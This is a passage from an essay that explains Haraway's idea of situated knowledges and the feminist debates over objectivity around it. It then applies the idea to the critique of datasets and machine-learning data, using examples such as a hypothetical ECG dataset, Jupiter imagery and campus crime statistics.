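# Haraway's Situated Knowledges and the Critique of Data and Datasets

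## The dispute over objectivity that Haraway joined

Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988) is an essay on what objectivity could mean for people who distrust much of what scientists have claimed in its name. Haraway, an American historian of science, argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and that being objective means taking responsibility for that position instead of pretending not to have one. The essay appeared in *Feminist Studies* and was part of a dispute about the sciences among feminist philosophers, sociologists and historians. It does not discuss datasets, but scholars of data science and machine learning later used it to challenge the neutrality of the datasets their field relies on.

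### How people make a dataset

A dataset is a collection of recorded items that somebody has selected and arranged, either for analysis or for training and testing a model. A model, in machine learning, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers on examples. Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and flags the ones that show a heart attack. (The hospital and its figures are invented.)

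Staff first collect the tracings. The easy source is the hospital's own archive, so the dataset will hold tracings from people who came to this hospital, whose doctors thought the test worth ordering, and whose files survived the last change of software. Then somebody chooses the categories. Two might be enough, "heart attack" and "no heart attack", though a cardiologist might want a third for old damage and a fourth for tracings too poor to read. Every tracing has to go into one of the chosen categories.

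The next step is annotation, in which workers, usually paid, attach a label to each item by following written instructions. Here, three cardiologists would label each tracing, and they will not always agree. The hospital needs one label per tracing, so it applies a rule, commonly a majority vote. If two doctors choose "heart attack" and one does not, the dataset records "heart attack", often with no record of the dissent. Engineers call the resulting labels the ground truth, meaning the labels they treat as correct when they train or score a model. In this case the ground truth is the majority opinion of three doctors. If the staff had used each patient's later blood tests instead, the same tracings would have had a different ground truth, and probably a better one.

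Last, the engineers split the collection. Of 10,000 tracings, they might use 8,000 for training. The program guesses the label for each tracing, and a procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the program's numbers slightly to bring the next guess closer. The engineers then run the finished model on the other 2,000 tracings and count how often its output matches the label. This score measures agreement with these labels on the kinds of cases the archive happened to contain. If 1,800 of the test tracings come from men and 200 from women, and the model matches the label for 95% of the men and 70% of the women, it matches 1,710 plus 140 labels, or 92.5% overall. The overall score doesn't show that the model fails to match the label for three women in ten.

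Some datasets have no annotators. Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text provides the right answer, but people still choose which texts to include.

### Accuracy, freedom from values and the view from nowhere

When people call a dataset like this one objective, they may mean that it is accurate, in that the patients labeled "heart attack" did have heart attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls this ideal "faithfulness to facts", and it is the one most people think of first.

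People who call a scientific result objective may also mean that no value judgments went into it. Philosophers who defend this second ideal accept that interests steer the choice of problems and the use of results, and that values such as simplicity and predictive accuracy are legitimate standards. But they want to keep moral, political and social preferences out of the steps in between, where scientists gather evidence and decide what to accept.

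A record can meet the first ideal but not the second. The philosopher Julian Reiss gives the example of national income statistics, which treat a country that buys and sells its services as richer than one where families or the state provide the same services. An auditor could confirm every entry, but the statistics would still depend on a judgment about what counts as wealth. Labels raise the problem more sharply. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Heather Douglas later found such judgments in experiments on rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts disagreed over whether particular tissue samples were cancerous, and deciding how cautiously to classify them required considering the harm of underestimating the risk. The cardiologists face the same problem, since an instruction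 to mark "heart attack" when in doubt depends on the judgment that a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. For the hospital, this would mean keeping all three doctors' votes and letting the user decide. This is good advice, but it doesn't address the choice of categories, which somebody made before any doctor voted.

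The third ideal is a description of the world that does not depend on any particular observer's position. A resident of Durham, in the north of England, may find a day hot that a visitor from Mexico finds cold, but both will accept that it is 21°C. The thermometer's reading does not depend on which of them is observing, though its makers still had to assume some relation between temperature and the length of a column of fluid, and mercury, air and water give different readings between the freezing and boiling points. Measurements can be accurate enough for almost any purpose without a view from nowhere.

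That phrase became famous as the title of a 1986 book by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, *The View from Nowhere*. For Nagel, detachment comes in degrees. Nagel (1979) explained in *The Limits of Objectivity* that we step back from a view and form a new one that includes the old view and its relation to the world. We can often repeat this step, but some things, including appearances and perspectives, are in some respects best understood from a less detached position. Haraway's notes do not cite Nagel, and the "gaze from nowhere" that Haraway attacks does not include Nagel's qualifications about detachment.

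### The science question in feminism

By then, the standard classification of feminist positions in the dispute came from the American philosopher Sandra Harding's *The Science Question in Feminism* (1986). Feminism is a political movement, and politics is usually thought to spoil research. Yet in biology and the social sciences, many claims by researchers with plainly feminist motives looked better supported than the claims they were meant to replace. Harding asked how politicised research could have made inquiry more objective, and sorted the answers into three kinds, which are easiest to compare on a single case.

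One example comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* reports that doctors often failed to recognise heart disease in women, mainly because research had focused on men. It also cites a nationwide survey, published as late as 2017, in which 45% of women did not know that heart disease is the leading cause of death among women. In a hypothetical study that included only men, researchers follow several thousand of them, record what each felt in the hours before a heart attack, and publish the list as the warning signs of a heart attack. The list is accurate for those men, but doctors then use it for everybody.

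Feminist empiricism is Harding's name for the view that sexism in research is a bias that makes for bad science, and that scientists can correct it by following the rules they already profess more strictly. A feminist empiricist would say the heart study contains an ordinary error. The researchers drew a conclusion about people in general from a sample that left out women, and the remedy is to enrol women and run the study again. The position has a practical strength, since it doesn't ask scientists to adopt a new idea of what science is.

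Harding thought feminist empiricism was less stable than it looked. Feminist empiricists held that scientific method should give the same results whoever applies it, but also that women, or feminists of either sex, were more likely to get unbiased results. Harding added that movements for social liberation had done more for the objectivity of science than its methodological norms had, and that those norms cover the testing of hypotheses, while much bias enters earlier, when somebody decides what needs explaining. I think an empiricist can answer the first objection by granting that a person's history affects which errors that person notices, but not whether they are errors. The last objection is harder to answer. Following the rules of sampling can correct the sample in the heart study, but it doesn't explain why nobody had wondered about the women.

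Standpoint theory, the second answer, starts from that gap. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock set out an early and influential version in *The Feminist Standpoint*, first published in 1983 and reprinted in 2020. She drew on Marx, who proposed that only one of the two main class positions in capitalist society, the workers', allows a correct view of that society. Marx in turn drew on Hegel's account of a master to whom the slave's labour seems a mere extension of the master's will. Hartsock moved the argument from class to the division of labour between the sexes.

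Hartsock argued, roughly, that what people do all day shapes what they can easily understand. Besides working for wages, women did most of the work of feeding, clothing and raising other people, which kept them in touch with changing material things and with children, whom nobody can produce the way one produces a chair. Men who were free of that work could mistake their abstractions for the real world. Since men also held power, they could build institutions on those abstractions, and the ruling view came to look true because everyone had to live in those institutions. Hartsock therefore thought that the better view, or standpoint, "must be struggled for" through analysis and political effort to change these arrangements, and that women do not have it simply by being women.

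The Canadian sociologist Dorothy Smith, whom Harding put in the same group, gave an example that resembles the making of datasets. Researchers doing time-budget studies recorded how people spent their days and sorted the hours into labour and leisure. The division suits a man with a job, who is either working for an employer or doing as he likes. For a wife and mother, housework is neither, but the studies counted it as partly labour and partly leisure. Even if every hour were recorded accurately, the categories would still come from the lives of men with jobs.

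A standpoint theorist would therefore begin examining the heart study with women's daily lives, before turning to its sample. The researchers may have measured strain by hours of paid work. They may have held their clinics at times when nobody with small children could come. Even after they enrol women, they may record the women's symptoms as "atypical" because men's symptoms are already the standard.

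Harding also saw the problem with this. Class, race and culture divide women's experience, so it is unclear whether there can be one feminist standpoint or must be separate ones for Black and white women, or for Americans and Nigerians. Later critics challenged the theory much more strongly. The label is also used loosely. *Why Standpoint Matters* records a suspicion that "standpoint theory" may be little more than a product of Harding's own categories, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists Haraway among the theory's advocates, although Haraway wrote that "there is no single feminist standpoint".

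Harding's third group, the feminist postmodernists, turned the question "which women?" into a general doubt about any single account of reality. Jane Flax, a political theorist and psychotherapist, suggested that reality may appear to have a single structure only to someone in a position to dominate the whole. On this view, any story about "woman", like the older ones about "man", leaves out people who do not fit it, and feminists should instead look for solidarity among partial and mixed identities. A postmodernist would be wary even of the corrected heart study. Adding a column for women produces an average woman, and the researchers would then have to justify that average despite the differences between, say, a night nurse and a retired judge. Harding took the doubt seriously but questioned whether feminists could safely give up on a true account of the world while science served sexist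 and racist projects. Harding also rejected the idea that feminists were relativists, who hold that one account is better than another only relative to some standpoint, since feminists never held that sexist and antisexist claims were equally plausible. Harding did not choose among the groups and thought the tensions between them worth keeping for the time being.

### Strong social constructionism

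Haraway also argued against an opponent outside Harding's three. In the 1970s and 1980s, sociologists began to study laboratories much as anthropologists study villages, and some concluded that social processes account for what scientists accept as fact. Haraway's first note cites collections of this work and especially Bruno Latour's books.

The sociologist Harry Collins made one of the best-known arguments of this kind, about physicists' attempts in the 1970s to detect gravitational waves. To know whether a detection is correct, physicists have to know that the detector works, and to know that, they have to know that it gives correct results. But nobody yet knew what the correct result was. Collins held that the facts alone do not break this circle, and that scientists' careers, their community's interests and the prospects for future work help to break it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia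 of Philosophy's account, Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, replied that experimenters can calibrate their apparatus, rule out sources of error and rely on theories with independent support. Collins answered that what counts as reasonable is itself a social matter. He did not conclude that results are arbitrary, and Franklin's checks do not show that results reflect only the facts, so many positions between those extremes remain open.

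The strong version, which worried Haraway, leaves no such room. On this view, every line between insiders and outsiders to knowledge is a move in a struggle for power, and science is a form of persuasion. A strong constructionist would explain the success of the men-only heart study, perhaps shrewdly, by its sponsors, its journals and the standing of its authors. The same explanation would apply to the corrected study, so the constructionist would have no grounds for calling it the better account of women's hearts. Haraway admitted to having wanted this argument as a way to go beyond showing bias in science, which had "proved too easy anyhow", but complained that the result was "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". Haraway caricatured the strong view in places, and half conceded this by referring readers in a note to a "noncartoon version" of the argument.

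### San Francisco, March 1987

The chapter on standpoint theory in Harding's *The Science Question in Feminism* opens with questions that Haraway had asked in 1981, including whether feminists should adopt a theory of knowledge that denies any access to a real world. In March 1987, Haraway gave a commentary on the book at the American Philosophical Association's Western Division meetings in San Francisco. Her 1988 essay grew out of that commentary, and its subtitle, *The Science Question in Feminism and the Privilege of Partial Perspective*, begins with Harding's title.

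Haraway complained that feminists, Haraway included, had been trying to hold two positions that were hard to combine. One was the call for what Harding called a successor science, a better and more truthful science to replace the present one, which the empiricists and the standpoint theorists both wanted in their different ways. The other was the insistence that every claim to knowledge, including feminist claims, is a product of its history. Haraway wanted to keep that insistence together with "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world", and called the combination both contradictory and necessary.

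## What Haraway means by situated knowledges

Haraway argues that an account can be faithful to the world and still bear the marks of where it came from. On page 581 of the essay, she writes that feminist objectivity simply means "situated knowledges". These are claims to knowledge that people make from a particular place, that others can trace to that place, and for which someone is accountable. For example, if a medical textbook's list of warning signs depends on who did the research, when, and on whom, then other researchers would have written a different list. One may conclude that good researchers must cancel out such influences, or that no list is truer than the next. Both conclusions assume that an account shaped by its origins cannot be faithful to the world. Haraway sets out the problem on page 579 and spends most of the remaining pages arguing against that assumption.

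Haraway does not list her claims, and she often makes several at once, in sentences full of jokes and science fiction. In an interview that Lykke, Markussen and Olesen published as *There are always more things going on than you thought!* (2000), she said she likes a sentence to have questioned itself by the time it ends. Her argument can be set out in order as seven claims, beginning with one about eyes.

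### Eyes and cameras

Haraway chose sight because people had so often used it as an image of the detached observer who sees everything from nowhere, and she wanted to reclaim it. She argued that all vision, in machines as well as animals, is from somewhere and works by some means. She learned this partly on walks with her dogs, when she wondered how the world looks to an animal with few cells for colour and no fovea, the spot on the retina that gives people their sharpest sight, but with a large part of its nervous system devoted to smell (p. 583). A dog and its owner on the same path perceive different things, and neither perceives everything.

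Haraway argues that instruments don't free people from having a point of view, though with enough of them it can seem that way. On page 581 she lists ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging, scanning electron microscopes, satellites and cameras small enough to film the gut of a marine worm. Her reason is that each device registers certain signals, ignores others and turns what it registers into a picture by specific steps. An electron microscope doesn't use visible light, so when a magazine prints a full-colour "snapshot" of an immune cell fighting a virus, somebody has added the colours.

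The essay's examples are imaging instruments of this kind, not datasets. It mentions artificial intelligence once, in the same list, in connection with "graphic manipulation systems".

### The god trick and its twin

The "god trick" is Haraway's name for claiming to see everything from nowhere (p. 581). She objected that nobody can locate such claims, and she called unlocatable claims irresponsible, meaning "unable to be called into account" (p. 583). Suppose a textbook prints the list of warning signs from the men-only heart study. If it says that the study included only men, a doctor treating a woman can ask whether the list applies to her. If it just gives "the warning signs of a heart attack", the list is no less accurate, but the doctor has no reason to ask about its limits.

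Haraway thought the god trick was easier for people in what she called unmarked positions, above all white men, who have the power "to represent while escaping representation" (p. 581). In the heart study, for example, nobody labels the men's symptoms as male.

The god trick doesn't depend on anyone believing in a view from nowhere. It is therefore not a straw man, even though Haraway thought that only nonscientists held that belief, "including a few very trusting philosophers" (p. 576). The researchers may know that they studied only men, and the list can still reach the textbook without that fact.

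Haraway's argument leaves room for some general claims. She wrote that partiality, not universality, is the condition for being heard to make rational claims (p. 589). Read strictly, this would count against the statement that water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure, but her reason supports only a narrower objection to claims whose makers nobody can find or question. Anyone can find out how people established the boiling point and repeat the work, so the claim applies to all water at that pressure, even though the people who made it worked in particular laboratories.

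Haraway rejected relativism, the apparent alternative, for the same fault. She called it "the perfect mirror twin" of totalization, the claim to a single complete view (p. 584). The relativist she had in mind treats all positions as equal, and would say that the men-only list is true for the people who wrote it and the corrected list is true for the people who wrote that one. Nobody then has to explain what difference a position makes or defend one list against the other.

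Haraway's argument against relativism works against the view that all positions are equally good, but less well against a more careful relativist, who says that accounts are better or worse only by the standards of some standpoint and then names that standpoint. This relativist has given a location and can answer questions about it. In her interview with Lykke and colleagues, Haraway accepted their description of her work as a path between standpoint feminism and relativism, but added that her position was not "anti-relativist" either. That remark is more consistent with an objection to one kind of relativism than her sweeping language in 1988 was.

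Harding had already denied that feminists were relativists. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) took up the term "God-trick" and distinguished more explicitly between observing that people hold different beliefs and judging those beliefs equally good (p. 61). She suspected that "valid for you, valid for me" is sometimes the most that powerful people can bear to concede to their critics.

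### Answering for a picture of Jupiter

The best-known claim in "Situated Knowledges" is that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" (p. 583), where "partial" means incomplete. For Haraway, an account is objective when others can find its limits and location, and when its makers are answerable for what they have learned to see. She did not think a view was good just because it was limited, and wrote that "not just any partial perspective will do" (p. 585).

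Haraway illustrates this with a 1987 book for the centenary of the National Geographic Society. It closed with chapters on outer and inner space, and the outer space chapter included brilliant colour pictures of the outer planets. Haraway noticed that readers saw the pictures both as records of what is simply there and as heroic feats of technology (p. 582). The book celebrated the machinery while leaving the impression that the machinery had not shaped the view. She credited her colleague Jim Clifford with spotting the pictures' "land ho!" effect, which lets a reader at home feel present at the discovery.

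The probes sent back numbers. Haraway doesn't name the probes, but the two Voyager craft that passed Jupiter in 1979 are good examples. Their cameras measured brightness through one coloured filter at a time, and the craft radioed each frame to Earth as a grid of values. Staff lined up frames from different filters, allowing for the planet's rotation between exposures, and combined them into one colour picture. The cameras had no red filter, so staff commonly used orange in place of red.

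Technicians then enhanced the images. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two neighbouring bands of cloud measure 140 and 150 on a scale from 0 to 255. They would look almost the same on a page. To show the structure of the clouds, a technician can stretch the range from 130 to 160 over the whole scale. The value 140 becomes (140 − 130) × 255 / 30, which is 85, and 150 becomes 170. The difference grows from 10 to 85, so a faint change of shade becomes a bold stripe.

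The stretched picture reliably shows where the bands lie and which is brighter, but not what a traveller would see from a window. A reader who knows only that it is "a photograph of Jupiter" can't tell which of these uses is safe. Given the numbers 130 and 160, the reader can reverse the calculation and recover the original 140 and 150. By publishing the two numbers, the technician lets other people check the picture without changing what it shows.

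Haraway thought people should understand such systems "technically, socially, and psychically" (p. 583). She lists questions to ask of any way of seeing, including what it is for, whom one sees with, and who interprets the result (p. 587). For Jupiter, a meteorologist tracking clouds and an editor choosing an attractive illustration may want different parts of the same data. The funders' reasons for paying for the probe also affected where it went and what it carried. A reader who feels the thrill of arriving at Jupiter should know how the page produces that feeling.

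Haraway offers no rule for when an account of one's position is full enough. A picture's caption could give the filters, the stretch, the budget and the history of the agency, and a critic could still ask who wrote the caption. A practical rule would be to include whatever might change how a reader uses the picture, though applying it takes judgment, and someone has to be accountable for that judgment.

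### Seeing from below

Even if every view is partial, some may be better than others for a given purpose. Haraway thought there was good reason to trust the views of people with little power, which she called views from below (pp. 583–584), because such people have experience with the god trick. People who have been ignored, or described without being asked, know how an account can leave somebody out and still pass for complete, so they have a decent chance of noticing when it happens again. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to prefer their views in general.

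Haraway heavily qualified her preference for seeing from below. These positions are not "innocent", meaning they need the same criticism and interpretation as any other. More powerful people may romanticise them, or claim to see from them when they do not. Even for people who live there, seeing from below takes at least as much skill as the most advanced scientific imaging (p. 584). Anyone who takes up another person's vantage point is also accountable for doing so (p. 585).

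Suppose a doctor sends a woman home because her symptoms aren't on the list for heart attacks, and she turns out to be having one. She now knows that the list left out her symptoms, which the people who wrote it did not know. But she doesn't know from this what most women feel before a heart attack or what caused hers, and she may have mistaken her own pain for indigestion. Her experience gives researchers a strong reason to re-examine the list, but it can't replace that research. Haraway writes that subjugation "might be a visual clue" (p. 586).

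On the same page, Haraway writes, "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science". She argues that science comes from critical positioning, the work of examining where one stands and what one can see from there. One reason is that people do not have direct access even to themselves, since self-knowledge too depends on language and learned ways of interpreting experience. The other is that nobody has only one identity. As Trächtler puts it in a study of the essay, a scientist can be oppressed as a woman and dominant as a white, upper-class European, so we cannot tell from any single label what she is able to see.

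Some later readers nevertheless took situated knowledge to mean that people are confined to their own experience and cannot judge anyone else's. Hester (2024), in *Sight Beyond Site*, called this a misreading. It can also do political harm, since people who think they cannot understand a problem from outside may leave the work to those who suffer from it. Hester argues that thought always starts from a particular position but can move beyond it, because people can reason about things they have never lived through.

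### Joining views without adding them up

Haraway also opposed combining partial views into a whole, and wrote that "we must be hostile" to wholes built by "summing and subsuming parts" (p. 585). She argued that no one can occupy every position shaped by gender, race, nation and class, or be wholly in even one of them (p. 586).

To add things up, someone must first choose a common scale. Haraway accepted translation between kinds of knowledge, which she thought the sciences had always attempted. She used the word reductionism only for cases where one language "(guess whose?)" becomes the compulsory standard for all the translations (p. 580). A total built on such a standard repeats the god trick, because the result no longer shows who chose the scale.

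A patient might report that the pain began at four in the morning, after which an ambulance crew notes at seven that the patient is grey and sweating, and an electrocardiogram at eight looks normal. A hospital could convert these three observations into points and produce a score, but the score might come out as "moderate" and hide the disagreement between them. A doctor could also compare the observations directly and see the disagreement, which should prompt a second electrocardiogram because a tracing can look normal during a heart attack.

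Haraway's alternative was to connect partial views. She argued that a person whose own view is incomplete can join with somebody else "to see together without claiming to be another" (p. 586). Together they may reach a larger view, but they have to keep translating and correcting it, and she insisted that people reach it only by being "somewhere in particular" (p. 590).

Some partial views can be combined, as when the staff on the ground made one colour picture of Jupiter from three frames. This worked because the frames came from the same camera and the staff had aligned them and agreed on a common scale. Haraway criticised "easy" wholes, which leaves room for difficult ones, so her objection is best read as a demand that anyone who combines views show that the views share a measure and say who chose it.

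### The thing studied as an actor

The last claim concerns the thing being studied. Haraway thought feminists had avoided objectivity partly because an "object" sounded passive, like something for the scientist to use (p. 591). Feminists commonly separated sex, the biological body, from gender, the social meanings that people attach to it. Explaining everything by biology makes women's social roles look unchangeable, while explaining everything by society makes the body a "blank page" and leaves biologists with nothing to add. Haraway wanted to keep the body as something that affects what people can say about it, so she argued that situated knowledges require us to picture the thing studied as an actor and agent, never as just a screen or a resource (p. 592).

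Her clearest case is the study of people, who notice that researchers are studying them, have views about it and change what they do. A sociologist who forgets this will make gross errors (pp. 592–593). Haraway extended the point to animals, arguing that primatologists, many of them women, had redescribed the female primate, once seen as mostly passive, as active in nearly every respect (p. 594). She then extended it to the whole world, borrowing the figure of Coyote, the trickster of Native American stories from the Southwest, to describe the situation of people who have given up mastery but keep "searching for fidelity", knowing that the world will fool them.

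Haraway's idea that the objects of knowledge are agents is the part of her account that commentators most often pass over, according to Trächtler in *The world as witty agent* (2024). It is also the easiest part to find either obvious or absurd. Trächtler connects it with the French sociologist Bruno Latour's broad definition of an actor, which includes a hammer because driving a nail with one differs from driving it without one. On that definition, laboratory pigs and microscopes trivially take part in producing knowledge, and calling them agents seems to add only confusion. Trächtler replies that people have used the picture of a passive nature to justify exploiting both nature and the groups they classed with it, and that Haraway's objects do more than take part, since they are stubborn and may resist or evade the people who study them.

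The reply is strongest for people and animals. A rock can also surprise a geologist, but geologists who think of rocks as wholly passive already know that, and it isn't clear what they would do differently if they came to see the rock as an agent. Harding was more cautious. She granted that trees, rocks and electrons, unlike human communities, do not make themselves into historical actors, and argued only that scientists always encounter them through human meanings and earlier research (p. 64).

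### Faithful accounts without "realism"

Haraway committed herself on page 579 to faithful accounts of a "real" world. On page 593 she wrote that her approach "is not a version of 'realism,'" which she thought a poor way of engaging with an active world. The essay puts both "real" and "realism" in quotation marks, but this doesn't settle whether the two passages are consistent.

The remarks fit together if realism means what Haraway describes in the same paragraph, a world that lies still like a code for scientists to read. She rejects that picture because it leaves out what scientists bring to the encounter. Many philosophers who call themselves realists would reject it too. They hold only that the world does not depend on our opinions and that some accounts fit it better than others, so her objection doesn't apply to them. Hester, who stresses that Haraway trained as a scientist, reads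 her as committed to a reality that people can know beyond their own experience. Trächtler places her outside both realism and the view that scientists construct their objects.

Haraway's statement on page 595 that "'objects' do not preexist as such" is more difficult. If people make the objects, it is hard to see what an account of them could be faithful to. The example of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm wider than the Earth, helps answer this. The storm has no rim, so astronomers who want to measure its width have to decide where it ends. They might choose the line where the colour fades in a particular filter, or the line where the wind blows fastest, and get two different widths. In that sense the measurable object did not exist until somebody drew its boundary. But the storm still limits what astronomers can truthfully report, since it is in the southern hemisphere whichever boundary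 they choose.

Haraway's text supports this reading, since she denies both that the world speaks for itself and that it vanishes behind the person who interprets it (p. 593). She is committed to faithful accounts of the world (p. 579), so the essay doesn't support the claim that a description has nothing to get wrong. But she never says how to tell a faithful account from an unfaithful one, beyond continuing the criticism and expecting surprises, and she warns that no theory of representation "guarantees anything".

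### Bias, subjectivity, strong objectivity and positionality

An account can be free of any known bias and still be situated. Bias is a departure from some standard, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees high, and in principle people can correct it. Even a perfectly adjusted thermometer measures only one quantity at one spot. Finding a bias therefore does not show that Haraway was right, and removing one does not produce a view from nowhere. Haraway had found exposing bias "too easy" (p. 578), and her proposal does not return to a contest between biased and unbiased science.

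Other people can examine how a situated view came about, and Haraway wrote that situated knowledges "are about communities, not about isolated individuals" (p. 590). They are not subjective in the everyday sense of private feeling or taste. Cameras and satellites, which presumably have no feelings, also have situated views in her sense.

Harding's idea of strong objectivity is close to Haraway's idea of situated knowledges. Harding opened her 1993 essay with Haraway's sentence equating feminist objectivity with situated knowledges, and then asked what researchers should do about it. When different teams repeat an experiment, they expose the values on which they differ but not the values they all share, because shared values don't make the results vary (p. 57). Harding therefore thought the usual ideal of value-free research was too narrow, since it catches only the values on which people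 already admitted to the field disagree. She also thought it was too broad, since it tries to remove every value, including democratic ones that have improved research (pp. 70–71). Strong objectivity requires researchers to study themselves and their society as critically as they study the objects of their research (p. 69).

In the heart study, that would mean investigating why a whole profession found it natural to enrol only men. Harding held that researchers can do this properly only by starting from the lives of people whom the profession has pushed aside. Researchers take their questions from those lives but may find the answers elsewhere (p. 62). Harding therefore sets a standard for research and recommends a starting point, whereas Haraway describes what any knowledge claim is like, including one that depends on a satellite, and is warier of starting points.

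Positionality began as a theory of identity. The philosopher Linda Alcoff (1988) wanted to say what the word "woman" means without claiming that all women share an inner nature or concluding that the word means nothing. She proposed that it identifies people by their position in a shifting network of economic conditions, institutions and other people, much as a chess pawn is safe or in danger depending on where the other pieces stand (p. 433). Women can also use that position to interpret the world. Alcoff thought that someone who becomes a feminist may learn no new facts but comes to view the old ones from a different position (p. 434). She published this theory in the same year as Haraway's essay and did not offer it as a theory of objectivity.

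The word now commonly refers to the social position from which a researcher works, and in that sense it has become confused with situated knowledge. Baptiste Lanaspeze and Marin Schaffner, who introduced the 2026 French edition of the essay, *Savoirs situés*, observed that people increasingly invoke the term when they list their gender, race and class, as if the list were a kind of knowledge. Haraway had made a similar complaint in an interview that Trächtler quotes, calling it "a little flat" to take "situated" to mean only one's identifying marks and literal location. A researcher who writes "I am a white, middle-class cardiologist" at the top of the heart study has disclosed a position, but the reader still needs to know that the study enrolled only men.

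## From situated knowledge to data that are not neutral

Haraway's essay is about cameras, scanners and satellites, so anyone who uses it to argue that datasets are not neutral has to add some steps to the argument. Scholars of computing began doing this about ten years after the essay appeared. Others reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point.

### From Cyc to *Data Feminism*

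Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) drew on Haraway to critique artificial intelligence. One of its targets was Cyc, a project whose staff tried to write down common sense as a long list of statements that a computer could reason with. One statement was that a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the speed limit. The designers tagged it as knowledge rather than belief because they thought nobody would dispute it. Adam argued that such statements look uncontroversial only from the builders' position. A driver whom the police often stop on small pretexts might well have disputed this one, and the tag did not show whose driving it described. Furnival, who also used Cyc as an example in a paper on artificial intelligence and law, objected that such systems can appear "perspectiveless".

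In 2012, danah boyd and Kate Crawford defined big data partly as a mythology, a widespread belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Their argument concerns the claims people make for such data and does not depend on Haraway's account of vision. Lisa Gitelman's 2013 collection, *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, took a historical approach. In its introduction, Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argued that data are never raw, because people shape them before anyone analyses them.

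D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) brought these lines of argument together in *Data Feminism*. They credit Haraway with the idea that all knowledge is situated, and Gitelman and Jackson with the idea that data reach the analyst already cooked (p. 159). Their plainer version of Haraway's idea, "context matters" (p. 152), is easy to remember but leaves out her demand that somebody answer for the claim. The chapter opens with a stronger thesis, that data are "not neutral or objective" but "the products of unequal social relations" (p. 149).

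### Four senses of "neutral"

Suppose a city compiles a list of broken street lamps from residents' phone calls. If every lamp on the list is broken, the list is neutral in the sense of being accurate. It may still be unrepresentative, because people in some districts seldom call the city. It also isn't free of value judgments, since somebody decided that a flickering lamp counts as broken and a dim one does not. And if the city repairs lamps in the order of the list, it has unequal effects, because the districts that seldom call will stay dark longest.

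Evidence against neutrality in one sense is not evidence against it in another. The city could make up for the missing calls by sending an inspector down every street, but it would still have to tell the inspector what level of light counts as too dim.

### From choices to a partial perspective

The argument from situated knowledges to data runs roughly as follows. People make datasets for purposes, and making one requires choices that the facts alone do not determine. These choices reflect the makers' positions and interests. A dataset is therefore a partial perspective, and anyone who presents it as plain fact performs the god trick. Neither Haraway nor D'Ignazio and Klein set out the argument in this form, but it is a fair reconstruction of how D'Ignazio and Klein's book uses Haraway's essay.

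It is hard to deny that people make datasets for purposes, though a dataset can acquire new ones, as when engineers train a model on tracings that a hospital recorded to treat its patients. This alone does not establish whether data are neutral in any sense.

The claim about choices is also true, but facts about the world settle some of those choices. Suppose a file of men's heights has an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 7 cm. Analysts often drop any value more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 154 cm or above 196 cm. This rule correctly removes a height mistyped as 1,750 cm, because no man is that tall, but it also removes the height of a man who really is 205 cm tall. Whether he belongs in the file depends on its purpose. A shirt manufacturer might drop him, but a designer of emergency exits should keep him.

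In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe an assignment from an introductory data science course they took as students. They had to build a model of insurance risk from medical records and remove the people whom the procedure flagged as anomalous. They recognised themselves among the groups they were removing. The assignment included a question about the people in the discarded records, but the students' answers did not change the next step. Their account is testimony about how one course taught data cleaning, and it does not measure how the cleaning affected the model's predictions. It does show how a judgment about whom a model should serve can pass for data cleaning, since the word "noise" covered both typing errors and unusual patients.

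Choices also come earlier, when people decide what to collect. K4R Observatory, a website that tracks news of kidnappings in Nigeria, searches for words such as "kidnapping", "abduction" and "hijacking", but not "ransom". Only about 17% of the reports it finds mention an explicit ransom demand, so limiting the collection to those would exclude most of it, though someone studying extortion might prefer the smaller collection.

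Whether such choices reflect the choosers' interests is a separate question that requires evidence. The best example in *Data Feminism* is the record of sexual assaults on American campuses (pp. 157–159). The Clery Act of 1990 requires colleges to publish their crime figures. In 2016, three journalism students at Emerson College noticed that Williams College, which is small and rural, seemed to have an epidemic of sexual assault, while Boston University, which is large and urban, reported strikingly few cases for its size. The students compared the official figures with anonymous surveys, consulted experts and interviewed survivors. They concluded that the truth was closer to the reverse, because many colleges with high figures spent more on support for survivors, and so more survivors came forward.

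The government fines colleges that fail to report assaults. But the colleges do their own counting, and no college wants to tell applicants' parents that it has a high rate of assault. Because the colleges had a stake in what they recorded, the figures are unrepresentative and skewed in their favor. A reader who takes them as rates of assault will be wrong about the facts.

An analyst who drops the tall man from the data, by contrast, gains nothing by it and probably followed a textbook rule. The choice may reflect the analyst's position, since shorter analysts are less likely to worry about tall people, but it serves nobody's interest. "Unequal social relations" describes the campus figures well, but the mere fact that people made choices about data does not imply such relations.

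The next claim, that a dataset is a partial perspective, does not depend on the claim about interests. In Haraway's sense, partial means incomplete, and a dataset is incomplete as soon as somebody has chosen what to record. Readers who take "partial" to mean "prejudiced" will think the argument has proved more than it has. A partial account can still be perfectly true, as careful users of the argument agree. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) applied feminist theories of knowledge to techniques that score how much each input contributed to a model's output. They found that these techniques favour some values over others, which they considered no fault in itself unless one aspires to a view from nowhere. They added that some views can still be "less false" than others. They criticised the makers and users of the techniques for often failing to acknowledge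 the partiality.

### Charts, maps and the god trick

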